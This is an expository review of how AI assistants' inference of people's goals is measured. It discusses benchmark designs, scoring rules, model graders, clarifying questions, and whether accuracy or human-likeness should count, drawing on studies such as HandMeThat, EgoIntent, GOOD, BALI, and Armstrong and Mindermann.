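The closest test of a newer model uses different problems. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 400 household episodes from the HandMeThat v2 benchmark. In each episode, a person does some chores and then asks a robot for something, and the robot has to identify the right object within seven steps. The text lists every object and its relevant properties, so errors in visual perception can't explain a failure.

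| What the request requires | GPT-5, prompted to reason about the person first | GPT-5, with added stories and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the words literally | 81% | 83% |
| Inferring the goal from earlier actions | 18% | 18% |
| Also reasoning about the choice of words | 8% | 7% |
| Strong assumptions about preferences | 7% | 8% |

The top row works as a control. GPT-5 can evidently read the scene and find an object when the words identify it, so the drop to 18% must come mostly from having to work out what the person is doing.

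Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared the two methods with a paired test on the episodes. They averaged three runs per episode, took the difference between the methods, and checked how often randomly swapping the methods' labels produced a gap as large as the real one. The overall difference was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.3. This "no significant difference" is informative because the interval rules out any sizeable advantage for either method, which the Tomcat study couldn't do with only 20 scenarios.

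The low scores are harder to interpret because the study has no human participants and the benchmark's makers designed the hardest episodes so that the evidence doesn't fully determine the answer. A person might get 40% or 90% of the second group right, and an ideal observer might not do much better than 8% on the last. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the scores also don't show how well the stronger models of 2026 would do.

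## How are inferences scored when the goal is not on a list?

A person's stated goal can differ from the one they have in mind. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays immediately with all the money in the customer's checking account, which leads to overdraft fees. The customer had expected it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month.

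Nobody could list in advance everything that "pay my rent" might mean. Without such a list, there is no ready posterior to score with top-1 accuracy, log loss or the Brier score. If the assistant writes down its guess instead, someone still has to decide whether "pay the landlord on the 30th" is close enough to what the customer wanted. The customer may not have a complete answer either. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", later settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions that it can't contain dairy only after the assistant asks a question.

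Researchers can score assistants in several ways when the goal is not on a list. Each method sets in advance something that is left open in ordinary use, and that choice affects what the score means.

### Multiple choice

The simplest solution is to return to a fixed list of goals. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao et al., 2025) does this for smart glasses meant to work out what the wearer wants with little or no instruction. In the benchmark, 348 people wearing camera glasses acted out 165 scripts, producing 3,477 short recordings. In one script, the wearer puts an object in a recycling bin and has a different kind of object in front of them. The correct goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the script, but a real person at a recycling bin might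 want something else.

Each question offers the correct goal and three wrong ones from other recordings. To choose the wrong ones, a program converts each goal's wording into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that goals with similar meanings get similar numbers. Hard questions use wrong goals between the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity to the correct one, and easy questions use wrong goals from the bottom 80%. If the correct goal is to search for how to train a dog to sit, the hard options include searching for uplifting videos, such as dog videos, and searching for how to take care of a tree. The easy ones include playing a morning meditation and adding chicken to a grocery list.

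People chose correctly on 97% of the easy questions and 93% of the hard ones, while the best model scored 91% and 84%. The recordings were the same, so the harder wrong options alone nearly doubled the model's error rate, from 9% to 16%. Accuracy therefore depends as much on the options as on the model. Even the hard options aren't very hard, because anyone who sees a dog can rule out the tree. "Search for how to train a dog to stay" would be a much better test, but it might fall in the most similar 1% of goals, which the researchers left out, presumably because some of them would also be correct.

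The hard questions may also hint at the correct answer. The program picks wrong options that all resemble the correct goal but resemble each other as little as possible. The correct goal will therefore tend to be the option most like the other three, so a model could beat the 25% expected from guessing even without the recording. Running the models on the options alone would show how much this raises their scores.

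The human scores come from 584 questions, each answered by three people. Veerabadran and colleagues used only recordings where their annotators agreed almost perfectly about what was happening and where the goal could be worked out from the video and sound. In other recordings, the clue that reveals the goal is in a calendar, a message or the wearer's past habits, which people found hard to read through the researchers' tool. The 97% and 93% therefore apply to unusually clear cases.

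Picking the goal from four options is also easier than coming up with it. On the full set of recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right but averaged 0.55 out of 1 when it had to write the goal without being given options. The two tests can rank models differently. A small Qwen model scored higher than a Llama model on multiple choice (72% against 43%) but lower on written goals (0.25 against 0.32). An assistant in use has to come up with the goal, so the written test is closer to the real task.

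### Free-text answers graded by a model

When an assistant writes out a goal instead of choosing one from a list, its answer has to be graded. Veerabadran and colleagues gave a language model the written answer, the correct goal and the clues in the script, and had it award 1 for a very relevant goal, 0.5 for a borderline one and 0 for an irrelevant one. They describe GPT-4.1's average of 0.55 as producing relevant goals 55% of the time. But an assistant would also average 0.55 if its goals were very relevant 10% of the time and borderline the other 90%, and it would be very different to use from one whose goals were very relevant 55% of the time and irrelevant the rest.

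To check the grader, the researchers had people who hadn't seen the script watch the recordings and rate seven written goals for each. They then checked, for pairs of goals for the same recording, whether the grader and a person agreed on which goal was better, or agreed that the two were equally good. The table compares several ways of grading.

| Grader | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|
| Model that sees the correct goal and the script's clues | 76.8% |
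| Another person | 75.2% |
| Program that picks the nearest multiple-choice option | 67.8% |
| Model that sees only a description of the video | 63.0% |
| Program that compares the wording with the correct goal | 59.5% |

The best grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this check covers only the order of the goals. If people rate two goals 1 and 0.5 and a stricter grader rates them 0.5 and 0, they agree on the order, but the grader's average is half a point lower. The 76.8% is therefore good evidence for the ranking of models and much weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 deserves a score of 0.55.

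In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) also checked the level of the scores. Their benchmark has 3,014 short steps from first-person videos of activities such as cooking and repairs. Each clip stops just before the result of the step becomes visible. The model being tested writes what the person is trying to do, why the step matters to the larger task, and what the person will do next. A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human-written reference.

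Three people scored 300 of the same answers as the grader. Their consensus scores and the grader's had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The grader's scores differed from the consensus by 9.8 points on average, but their mean was only 0.4 points lower. The errors therefore nearly cancel out over many answers, but the score of any single answer could easily be wrong by ten points.

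The grader did worst on the next action, with a rank correlation of 0.67 and an average error of 15.6 points. This is probably because the question often has no single good answer. Of the steps people examined, they found that 38% had one predictable next action, 33% had several reasonable ones, and 29% were impossible to predict reliably. The main score still compares every answer with what the person in the video did.

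Pan and colleagues therefore added a second grader that watches the clip and rates whether the proposed action is feasible, without seeing the reference. One Qwen model scored 30 for matching the real next action and 73 for feasibility. The scores come from different graders, so the gap between them isn't a meaningful measurement, but it suggests that many of the "wrong" answers were reasonable. Feasibility is an easy standard to meet, though. After chopping an onion, a person could wash the knife, fry the onion or answer the phone, and an assistant that got out the frying pan would be useful in only one of those cases.

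On a subset of 320 steps, people averaged 70.7 and the best model 53.8, with a 95% interval for the gap of 13.8 to 20.0 points. For the next action alone, people averaged only 60.8. The human scores are useful mainly for showing that 100 is not a realistic target. The check on the grader appears to have used answers from six models, so it doesn't show whether the grader is equally fair to people's answers.

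A model can also score well on this test without following what the person was doing. Pan and colleagues gave four models the frames of each clip in a random order, and only one did significantly worse than with the correct order. Three of the four did better with just the last frame than with the whole clip. With only the scene's name, the models scored 34 to 41 points lower than with the clip, so they weren't just guessing from the type of scene. They seem to infer the goal mostly from how things look just before the step ends. Inverse planning relies on the path a person takes toward the goal, so two systems with similar scores on this test may be using quite different evidence.

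### Hidden parts of a known goal

Another approach starts with a goal made up of several exact conditions, hides some of them, and checks whether the assistant can infer the hidden ones. This removes the need for a grader with good judgement, because a program can compare two lists of conditions.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models this way on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and pointing satellites. In each problem, a person wants two to six conditions to be true at the end but tells a robot only some of them. The model receives the conditions the robot was given, a description of the world as it is, a description of the world as the person wrongly believes it to be, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It must then list every condition the person wants.

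In one of their examples, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand. The robot was told only about block 5. The table shows how different answers would score. Sikes and Sreedharan report the shares found and the exact matches. The last column adds F1, the combination of precision and recall that Elhadad and colleagues used.

| Answer | Conditions found | Hidden conditions found | Exact match | F1 |
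|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the condition already given | 33% | 0% | No | 0.50 |
| The given condition and block 2 in hand | 67% | 50% | No | 0.80 |
| All three conditions | 100% | 100% | Yes | 1.00 |
| All three and "block 1 on the table" | 100% | 100% | No | 0.86 |
| All three in a list of ten | 100% | 100% | No | 0.46 |

Scoring by the share of goal conditions found gives credit for repeating what the robot was told, and doesn't penalise a long list of guesses. Exact match avoids both problems, but it counts an inference with a harmless extra condition as a complete failure. For example, if block 1 starts on the table and the plan never moves it, even an ideal observer might not know whether its position is part of the person's goal, because the plan would be the same either way.

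The choice of score makes a large difference. On the satellite problems, a Qwen model found 74% of the conditions but got only 12% of the cases exactly right. These problems average about five conditions, and the robot already knows two of them, so repeating those two would score about 40%. The model found 55% of the hidden conditions. If it had an independent 55% chance of finding each of three hidden conditions, it would find all three 17% of the time. It got the hidden conditions exactly right in 15% of cases. The low exact-match score is therefore about as expected for a model that finds roughly half of the hidden conditions, and it doesn't point to a separate weakness.

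None of the models responded with a question when told to name the person's goals. Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models write questions and gave them answers from another language model that had access to the full goal. This helped in some cases and hurt in others. A Gemma model's exact matches rose from 13% to 42% on the block problems, while Qwen's fell from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers.

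After Qwen asked questions, the share of goal conditions it found fell only slightly, from 88% to 84%, but the share of its answers with unwanted conditions rose from 5% to 34%. A score that ignored unwanted conditions would have missed most of this harm. Gemma's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the model playing the person sometimes listed the goal conditions outright, which left little to infer.

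### Deleted details

The same idea works for requests in ordinary language, where the goal isn't a list of exact conditions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. Language models split each description into separate details, deleted between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant could then ask questions before writing its own full description of the image.

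For every deleted detail i there is a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?", and a weight wᵢ for how important the detail is. If H is the set of deleted details, and χᵢ is 1 when the assistant's description passes check i and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

recovered share = Σ_{i∈H} wᵢχᵢ / Σ_{i∈H} wᵢ

The sum covers only the deleted details, so the assistant gets no credit for repeating the request. If it recovers three of the four details deleted from a 20-detail description, it scores 75%, whereas counting all 20 details would give it 95%. The researchers mostly report results with equal weights, which gave nearly the same scores as the importance weights.

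They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with the recovered share as its reward. The table shows its results on 78 new images, where a simulated user answered every question.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per deleted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

The "no questions" column is a baseline that shows how many details the assistant can guess. Training didn't improve the guessing, so the gain must come from the conversation. But the trained assistant's questions were also much longer, so the gain could come from more conversation rather than better conversation. When the assistants chose how much to ask, the two trained versions led the untrained one by 45 to 58 points. After the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the amount of text, the lead fell to 6 to 17 points, and one of the four comparisons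 was no longer significant. This adjustment is probably too harsh, because it includes the length of the final description, which naturally increases as the assistant recovers more details.

The score also does not measure whether the assistant keeps the details in the request. It does not penalize invented details that contradict neither the request nor the checks, so an assistant could add a dog to the street scene and still score 100%.

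Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a study with 76 real people, who each did six rounds. In each round, participants looked at a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Because participants wrote their own requests, the researchers had no set of deleted details and couldn't calculate what share the assistant recovered. They instead used embeddings to measure how much closer the final description and image were to the target than the participant's first request would have been.

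| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity, descriptions | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, images | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant got better results with fewer questions and in less time, although people had to read and write more. This is better evidence than the simulated test because real people could misunderstand a question or give up. The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The gain was 0.035 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and we can't tell from that whether a participant would have noticed the difference. The study also didn't establish whether people were more satisfied with their images.

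### Candidate goals that the assistant proposes

An assistant can also write its own list of possible goals and revise it as it learns more. This restores something like a posterior, which shows how uncertain the assistant is. GOOD, a method from Ma and colleagues, uses a language model to propose sets of goals from the conversation, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest.

One version of GOOD ranks the candidates by having the language model compare them two at a time. The more likely one gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A candidate's score is its win points divided by its total points. For example, if A beats B and C, and B beats C, then A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.

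These scores add up to 1.5, so they aren't probabilities for a set of candidates in which exactly one is right. That suits goals such as "a vanilla cake" and "no dairy", which can both be true, but researchers can't use the scores directly in log loss or the multi-goal Brier score. They would first have to define the event that each score is meant to predict.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five answers each. When they gave the system 20 candidates, four rewordings of every answer, the tournament always put a correct one first. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate gave a correct one only 59% to 63% of the time. When the system had to generate its own candidates, the tournament was right 33% of the time, about the same as the simpler methods. Ranking candidates seems to be easier than generating them, and even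 a perfect ranking doesn't help if the right goal isn't on the list.

The researchers also tested GOOD as a full assistant for shopping, household tasks and coding, with simulated users and language-model graders. One baseline received the whole conversation and another received a summary. Neither kept an explicit list of goals. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat these baselines on the quality of the final result, at a somewhat higher cost. This comparison favours GOOD a little, because it takes the best of several versions after seeing the results. GOOD had a much larger lead on "interpretability", but as the researchers point out, this is expected because that score penalised systems that didn't display their goals.

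GOOD infers goals from conversation alone. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a robot system that also uses the person's actions. In a kitchen, a person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats and fruit. A language model proposes dishes that fit, such as fruit oatmeal or a parfait, and updates the list after every action. BALI then plans a few steps ahead and picks an action that suits the plausible dishes and the person's stated preferences.

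The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. For each system, the table shows how often its top guess was right (averaged over the steps of a session), how often the right dish was among its top three guesses, and how many unnecessary steps the robot added to a recipe of about 23 steps.

| System | Leading guess right | In top three | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model alone | 45.4% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
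| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

BALI without questions is the fairest comparison with GOOD, because the other versions of BALI get extra information from the person. The two methods' leading guesses were right almost equally often, but GOOD's robot took nearly three times as many unnecessary steps. In this test, GOOD chose an action for its single most likely goal, while BALI considered all the plausible ones. Scoring only the leading guess would have hidden this difference, as in the earlier example with two red keys. GOOD was also at a disadvantage because its designers built it for long conversations and it couldn't use the person's actions here.

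Some of BALI's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. With questions, its last wrong guess came on average 6% to 7% of the way through a session. If it was right from then on, its leading guess should have been right at least 93% of the time, but the reported figures are 75% and 79%. Giving the small-model version the full list of 30 dishes also lowered its accuracy with questions from 75% to 64%, which is odd because it made fewer mistakes. This may be because a guess in free wording is easier to count as correct than a choice from a list. The exact percentages aren't settled, but the difference in extra steps is large and doesn't depend on matching dish names.

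The setting was also open only from the robot's point of view, because the person always wanted one of 30 recipes. The person never changed their mind or made a mistake. Ghose and colleagues tried BALI with real people only three times, all with members of their research group.

### When is a question worth asking?

A score that rewards only correct inferences encourages an assistant to keep asking questions, while one that counts only interruptions encourages it to ask none. BALI has an explicit rule for balancing the two. It measures its uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities, the same quantity as an ideal observer's expected log loss, and asks when

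−Σ p(g) ln p(g) > C × ln(n)

where n is the number of plausible goals and C is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls to a minimum. Suppose C is 0.8 and there are two plausible dishes. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 and the threshold is 0.55, so BALI asks. If their probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, the entropy is 0.35, so it doesn't. It then picks the question whose answer it expects to reduce the entropy the most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

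BALI asked roughly two questions per session. The questions raised the accuracy of its top guess by around 20 points but saved only one or two unnecessary steps. The small saving makes sense because the right dish was already among its top three guesses 98% of the time, and the robot could often do something useful for all three. Whether saving one or two steps is worth two interruptions depends on the person, and the study didn't collect anyone's opinion on this.

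Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question differently, as the expected quality of the best result with the answer minus the expected quality of the best result without it. A question therefore has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. For example, asking what wood the table is made of may be worthless for a picture of a family at breakfast, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

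The two definitions can conflict. In the CLIPS puzzle where one yellow key serves every possible gem, an assistant that acts to reduce its uncertainty has a good reason to ask which gem the principal wants, while one that acts to get the right result would fetch the key without asking. A test that gives credit for clarifying questions should therefore include some cases where the goal is unclear but the right help is obvious, and count a question there as a mistake.

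Deciding when to stop asking questions is also hard. When Pranav M R and colleagues let their trained assistants choose how many to ask, the assistants stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one per deleted detail.

### Goals that are incomplete or change

All these tests need an answer key that someone wrote beforehand, whether a script, a reference answer, a set of deleted details or a recipe. The main objection to them is that people often have no fully formed goal to record in advance. Ma and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people construct their preferences as they go rather than just recalling them. If that's right, asking people to state their goal doesn't solve the problem. A goal stated at the beginning will be incomplete, and one stated at the end may have been shaped by the assistant's questions.

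In the cake shopper example, the score depends on timing. If the assistant guesses "no dairy" in the first minute, the guess is wrong based on what the shopper has said so far but right based on what they say later. People also leave things out even when they know exactly what they want. Participants in the image study could look at the target the whole time, but they still left out enough for good questions to make a difference.

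Ma and colleagues partly avoid the problem by scoring changes to the list of goals. A grader checks whether the conversation so far justifies the assistant's adding or removing each goal. This doesn't require a final answer, but it measures whether the assistant's inferences are reasonable, not whether they are correct.

A more direct solution is to show people the inferred goal and let them correct it. This is possible with GOOD because it keeps its goals in plain language, and Ma and colleagues propose studying such corrections in future work. The assistant might show "vanilla cake for 12, no nuts", and the shopper could change "nuts" to "dairy". Researchers could then count how many lines people delete, change or add, without writing an answer key.

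A line that nobody corrects may still be wrong. The person may not have read it, may not think it worth changing, or may have adopted it because it sounded good. Pranav M R and colleagues mention evidence that writers sometimes revise their own work to fit a machine's suggestions. A study could check for this by having some participants write down what they want before they see the assistant's version, and comparing their final goals with those of people who saw it first.

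## Which criterion should count when they disagree?

Suppose a woman picks up her key ring at eight in the morning and walks to the front door. She is going to fetch the post, and the ring holds her letterbox key, but nine out of ten onlookers would guess that she is about to drive to work. A home assistant could open the garage for her or turn on the light by the letterbox. The table shows four assistants that might serve her.

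| Assistant | What it goes by | Best guess | Accurate? | Human-like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Her steps, and what most people holding keys do next | Drive | No | Yes |
| Record-keeper | Six months of her mornings | Post | Yes | No |
| Snapshot reader | One picture of her standing by the umbrella stand | Umbrella | No | No |
| Listener | Her steps, and the remark "I think I heard the postman" | Post | Yes | Yes |

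In the last row, she makes a remark that the onlookers also hear. Without the remark, most people were wrong about her goal, so no assistant's best guess could have been both accurate and human-like. For best guesses, the two criteria conflict only in scenes that most people misjudge, so a test with few such scenes gives little reason to prefer either criterion.

Some conflicts disappear when the assistant is compared with people who have the same evidence. The record-keeper disagrees with the onlookers mainly because it has seen six months of her mornings and they haven't. Her husband, who has seen the same mornings, would probably also guess the post, and compared with him the record-keeper is human-like. The harder conflicts remain even when the evidence is the same, as in Baker and colleagues' maze, where the path to A ran along the efficient way to B.

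### The case for human-likeness

One argument for human-likeness is that it helps teamwork. Ying and colleagues start from the premise that people collaborate by simulating what their partner is thinking and will do next. They argue that a partner who reasons as people do is easier to simulate, which improves coordination and reduces mental effort. It should also make mistakes easier to correct. If the planner opens the garage, the woman can work out why and say, "No, just the post," whereas she couldn't tell why the snapshot reader handed her an umbrella on a dry day.

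The premise about simulation is the weakest, because she only needs to predict what the assistant will do, and she can learn that from experience. After a week with the record-keeper, she would expect the light to come on at eight. Human-likeness should help most at the start and in unfamiliar situations, when she has no experience to go by.

Those are also the situations in which a partial resemblance could mislead her. If an assistant has matched her expectations on fifty errands, she may assume that it also shares her common sense about letting strangers in. The editors' note in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that human-like social intelligence perhaps should not be the ultimate goal for AI, partly because giving it up may make people less inclined to see machines as human. A defender of human-likeness can reply that the problem is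 with partial resemblance, and that an assistant that resembled people in all respects would deserve her trust. But no test described so far comes close to measuring resemblance that broad. The next section covers experiments with real partners, which can test whether people work better with human-like assistants.

Another argument is that human judgement is the only standard available where no true answer exists. Some of an assistant's decisions, such as whether to open a user's garage unasked or mention that it has noticed her morning routine, depend on what people find appropriate. The argument also seems to apply to goals that someone hasn't fully formed. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that a goal can be partly unknown even to the person pursuing it, and that people discover some of their objectives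 only by acting.

However, the lack of a true answer doesn't make the onlookers' guess the right one. If 70% of onlookers expect a shopper to choose a chocolate cake and she chooses vanilla, nobody would say she got it wrong. The onlookers' ratings are a reasonable standard for how likely each cake looked beforehand, but the argument suggests a larger role for human judgement than that.

The third argument is that a single outcome can't show whether an assistant was right to be 80% sure, while ratings from 50 people provide a figure to compare its confidence with in every scene. If people are split and the assistant is 99% sure, it has either noticed something they missed or overlooked something they saw, and a developer would want to know which.

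This works only if people's uncertainty is about right. Suppose that on mornings that look like this one, the woman fetches the post 30% of the time and drives the other 70%, while onlookers give the post a probability of 10%. An assistant that reports 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.42. One that copies the onlookers scores 0.50, the same as it would get by calling the two goals equally likely. Matching people's uncertainty is useful for finding scenes to investigate, but it can't replace a check against what principals wanted.

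### The case against it

People misread each other in systematic ways. *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (Marcus and Davis, 2013) lists attributional biases and egocentrism among the findings that don't fit the view of people as near-optimal reasoners. A well-known attributional bias is to explain someone's behaviour by their character when the situation caused it. An assistant with this bias might see its principal take the stairs because the lift is broken, conclude that she likes exercise, and start planning longer walks for her.

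Which criterion should count depends on whether the principal was trying to communicate. Someone who asks for "the red key" chooses words she expects an ordinary listener to understand, so how most listeners would interpret them is good evidence of what she meant. The same is true of someone demonstrating a task to teach it. But someone walking to the letterbox isn't trying to tell onlookers anything, so a typical onlooker's interpretation of her steps isn't evidence of her goal in the same way. Human-likeness should therefore carry more weight in interpreting requests than in interpreting behaviour that wasn't meant for anyone.

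A more basic objection is that the assistant serves the principal. If a woman wants her post, opening the garage doesn't help her, even if nine onlookers agree that she wants it open. CLIPS was already more accurate than its raters, so training it to match them more closely could have made it worse at helping the principal.

When the question is what the principal wants and the answer is known, accuracy should decide. Outside the laboratory, nobody has written down the true goal, whereas a researcher can collect human judgements for any scene, which is a good reason to use them as a substitute. But the principal can often say what she wanted, and her answer should then take precedence over those judgements.

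The remaining objection is that an average hides minorities. In parts of Britain, "dinner" is the midday meal. Suppose 20 out of 100 principals use the word that way, and the raters come from the same population. An assistant that always takes "dinner" to mean the evening meal agrees with most raters, but it misunderstands those 20 principals every time they use the word.

Matching the full distribution of answers does not solve the problem. An assistant that chooses the evening meal for a random 80% of requests reproduces the raters' split perfectly, but it is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and misunderstands the minority on four requests out of five. Accuracy hides the problem too, because an assistant can score 80% whether it misunderstands everyone occasionally or always misunderstands the same fifth of people. Under either criterion, researchers can deal with this by reporting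 scores for each group of principals and recruiting raters who speak as the principal does. The obvious remedy for the assistant is to learn how its own principal uses the word.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

Preferring accuracy is less straightforward if behaviour can't reveal the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an assistant that already knows what a person would do in every situation. The assistant has to split this behaviour into a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which covers everything that turns those values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes.

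Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values.

Suppose a principal always steps left, where the yellow gem is, and never right, where the blue one is. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of stepping left | Value of stepping right | How the principal chooses |
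|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the best option |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option |
| 0 | 0 | Always steps left, whatever is there |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct these three explanations for any behaviour. The second sounds absurd, but the principal's steps are no evidence against it.

The Boltzmann rule has the same problem. In the first section's example, stepping left cost 1.39 units less than stepping right for someone who wanted the yellow gem, and with β = 1 they stepped left 80% of the time. Someone with β = −1 for whom stepping left costs 1.39 units more also steps left 80% of the time, because the probability depends only on the product of β and the cost difference. Doubling one and halving the other doesn't change which gem the person prefers, but reversing both signs changes which gem the assistant should fetch. Watching the person for longer, in this maze or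 any other, would not show which explanation is right.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, draws a comparison with physics, where it doesn't matter in practice which of two theories people use if both make all the same predictions. The choice between goals does matter for an assistant, because it uses the inferred goal to decide what to do. If it can't tell which of two gems the principal wants and tosses a coin, it can expect to lose half of what is at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

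The simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not identify its true goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the signs of both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one. The explanation that the agent always acts this way, whatever the rewards, is also very short once the behaviour itself has been described.

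A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity would then favour the explanations that nobody believes. This conclusion is less secure than the results about reversed goals and trivial explanations, which follow mathematically if the programming language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that realistic explanations are more complex, and they call the claim a conjecture.

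Accuracy tests mostly avoid the problem by design. The experimenter lists the possible goals, and the list includes "get the yellow gem" but not "avoid the yellow gem" or "step left whatever is there." The experimenter also often generates the principal's steps with a roughly rational planner, and the assistant assumes the same kind of planner. A high score then shows that the assistant can infer goals when it already knows roughly how the principal plans, but it is much weaker evidence that the assistant could tell a stranger's goals from their quirks. Elhadad and colleagues' recognisers did cope with biased walkers, but only because every training example was labelled with the walker's goal, which the walk itself doesn't contain.

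### Adding assumptions or asking

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and couldn't have been learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour.

Even modest assumptions narrow the choice a lot. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, β is positive, which rules out the principal who takes the worst option. To test for a habit of stepping left, the experimenter can swap the gems. Someone who wants the yellow gem will now step right, while someone with the habit will still step left. This test also assumes that the habit is tied to a direction, because a habit of walking towards yellow things would look just like wanting the yellow gem.

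This means human-likeness can contribute to accuracy. If human judgement contains the missing assumptions, an assistant that matches people's judgements across many varied scenes has probably picked up something similar. But people's assumptions can differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant trained on one group's judgements may therefore misread principals from another.

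Asking the principal what she wants can be much quicker than watching her. Suppose an assistant considers two explanations equally likely: she wants the yellow gem, or she wants the blue one but always steps left out of habit. Both predict a step to the left, so a hundred more such steps would leave the probabilities at 0.5 each. Now suppose the assistant asks whether she wants the yellow gem, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If she says yes, the probability that she wants it rises to 0.95.

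An answer is also behaviour, and a principal who always took the worst option would presumably give the wrong answer too. The question still helps, because it is much safer to assume that people usually answer simple questions truthfully than that they walk efficiently. The assumption about answers becomes less safe for larger goals. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. They argue that inference alone can't establish everything a person wants, and they favour systems that propose goals for people to endorse, revise or reject.

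### Do matching answers mean matching reasoning?

An assistant can give the same answers as people for different reasons. To distinguish these reasons, Ying and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description. The *computational* level covers what problem a system solves and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementational* level covers the physical machinery.

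CLIPS, for example, may resemble people at the computational level, since both look for the goal that best explains someone's steps and words. At the algorithmic level, it calculates with 33 values of β, which people presumably don't do, and at the implementational level it runs on computer chips. A high correlation with human judgements is evidence about the computational level only. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that even this inference has limits, citing the philosopher Ned Block's argument that a system such as an enormous table of stored answers could produce human-like outputs without any real thinking.

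The gap can be wide in practice. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's image study, networks with similar scores often relied on different parts of the picture, and several of these networks reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. To check that the differences weren't just random variation, the researchers trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points and used three methods to map which parts of a picture affected each copy's predictions. Copies of the same network usually produced similar maps.

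These networks can't all be using the cues that people use, and their scores don't show which of them do, if any. Combining several networks predicted the ratings even better, but that doesn't help explain how people make the judgement. The study concerns pictures rather than goals, and part of the disagreement could come from the mapping methods. But goal inference has similar shortcuts, such as guessing that the goal is the nearest gem.

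Matching answers may be enough if the developer is using the score to judge an assistant that will only face scenes like those in the test. But if the assistant will work in new homes with new people, the reasons behind its answers matter, because two assistants that agree on every tested scene can give different answers once a shortcut that one of them relies on stops working.

### Choosing the tasks and the model

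Marcus and Davis raise a related doubt about research that explains human thinking as Bayesian inference, the tradition behind inverse planning. They argue that a model's close match with people can depend on which tasks the researchers chose and which of many possible models they compared with the data.

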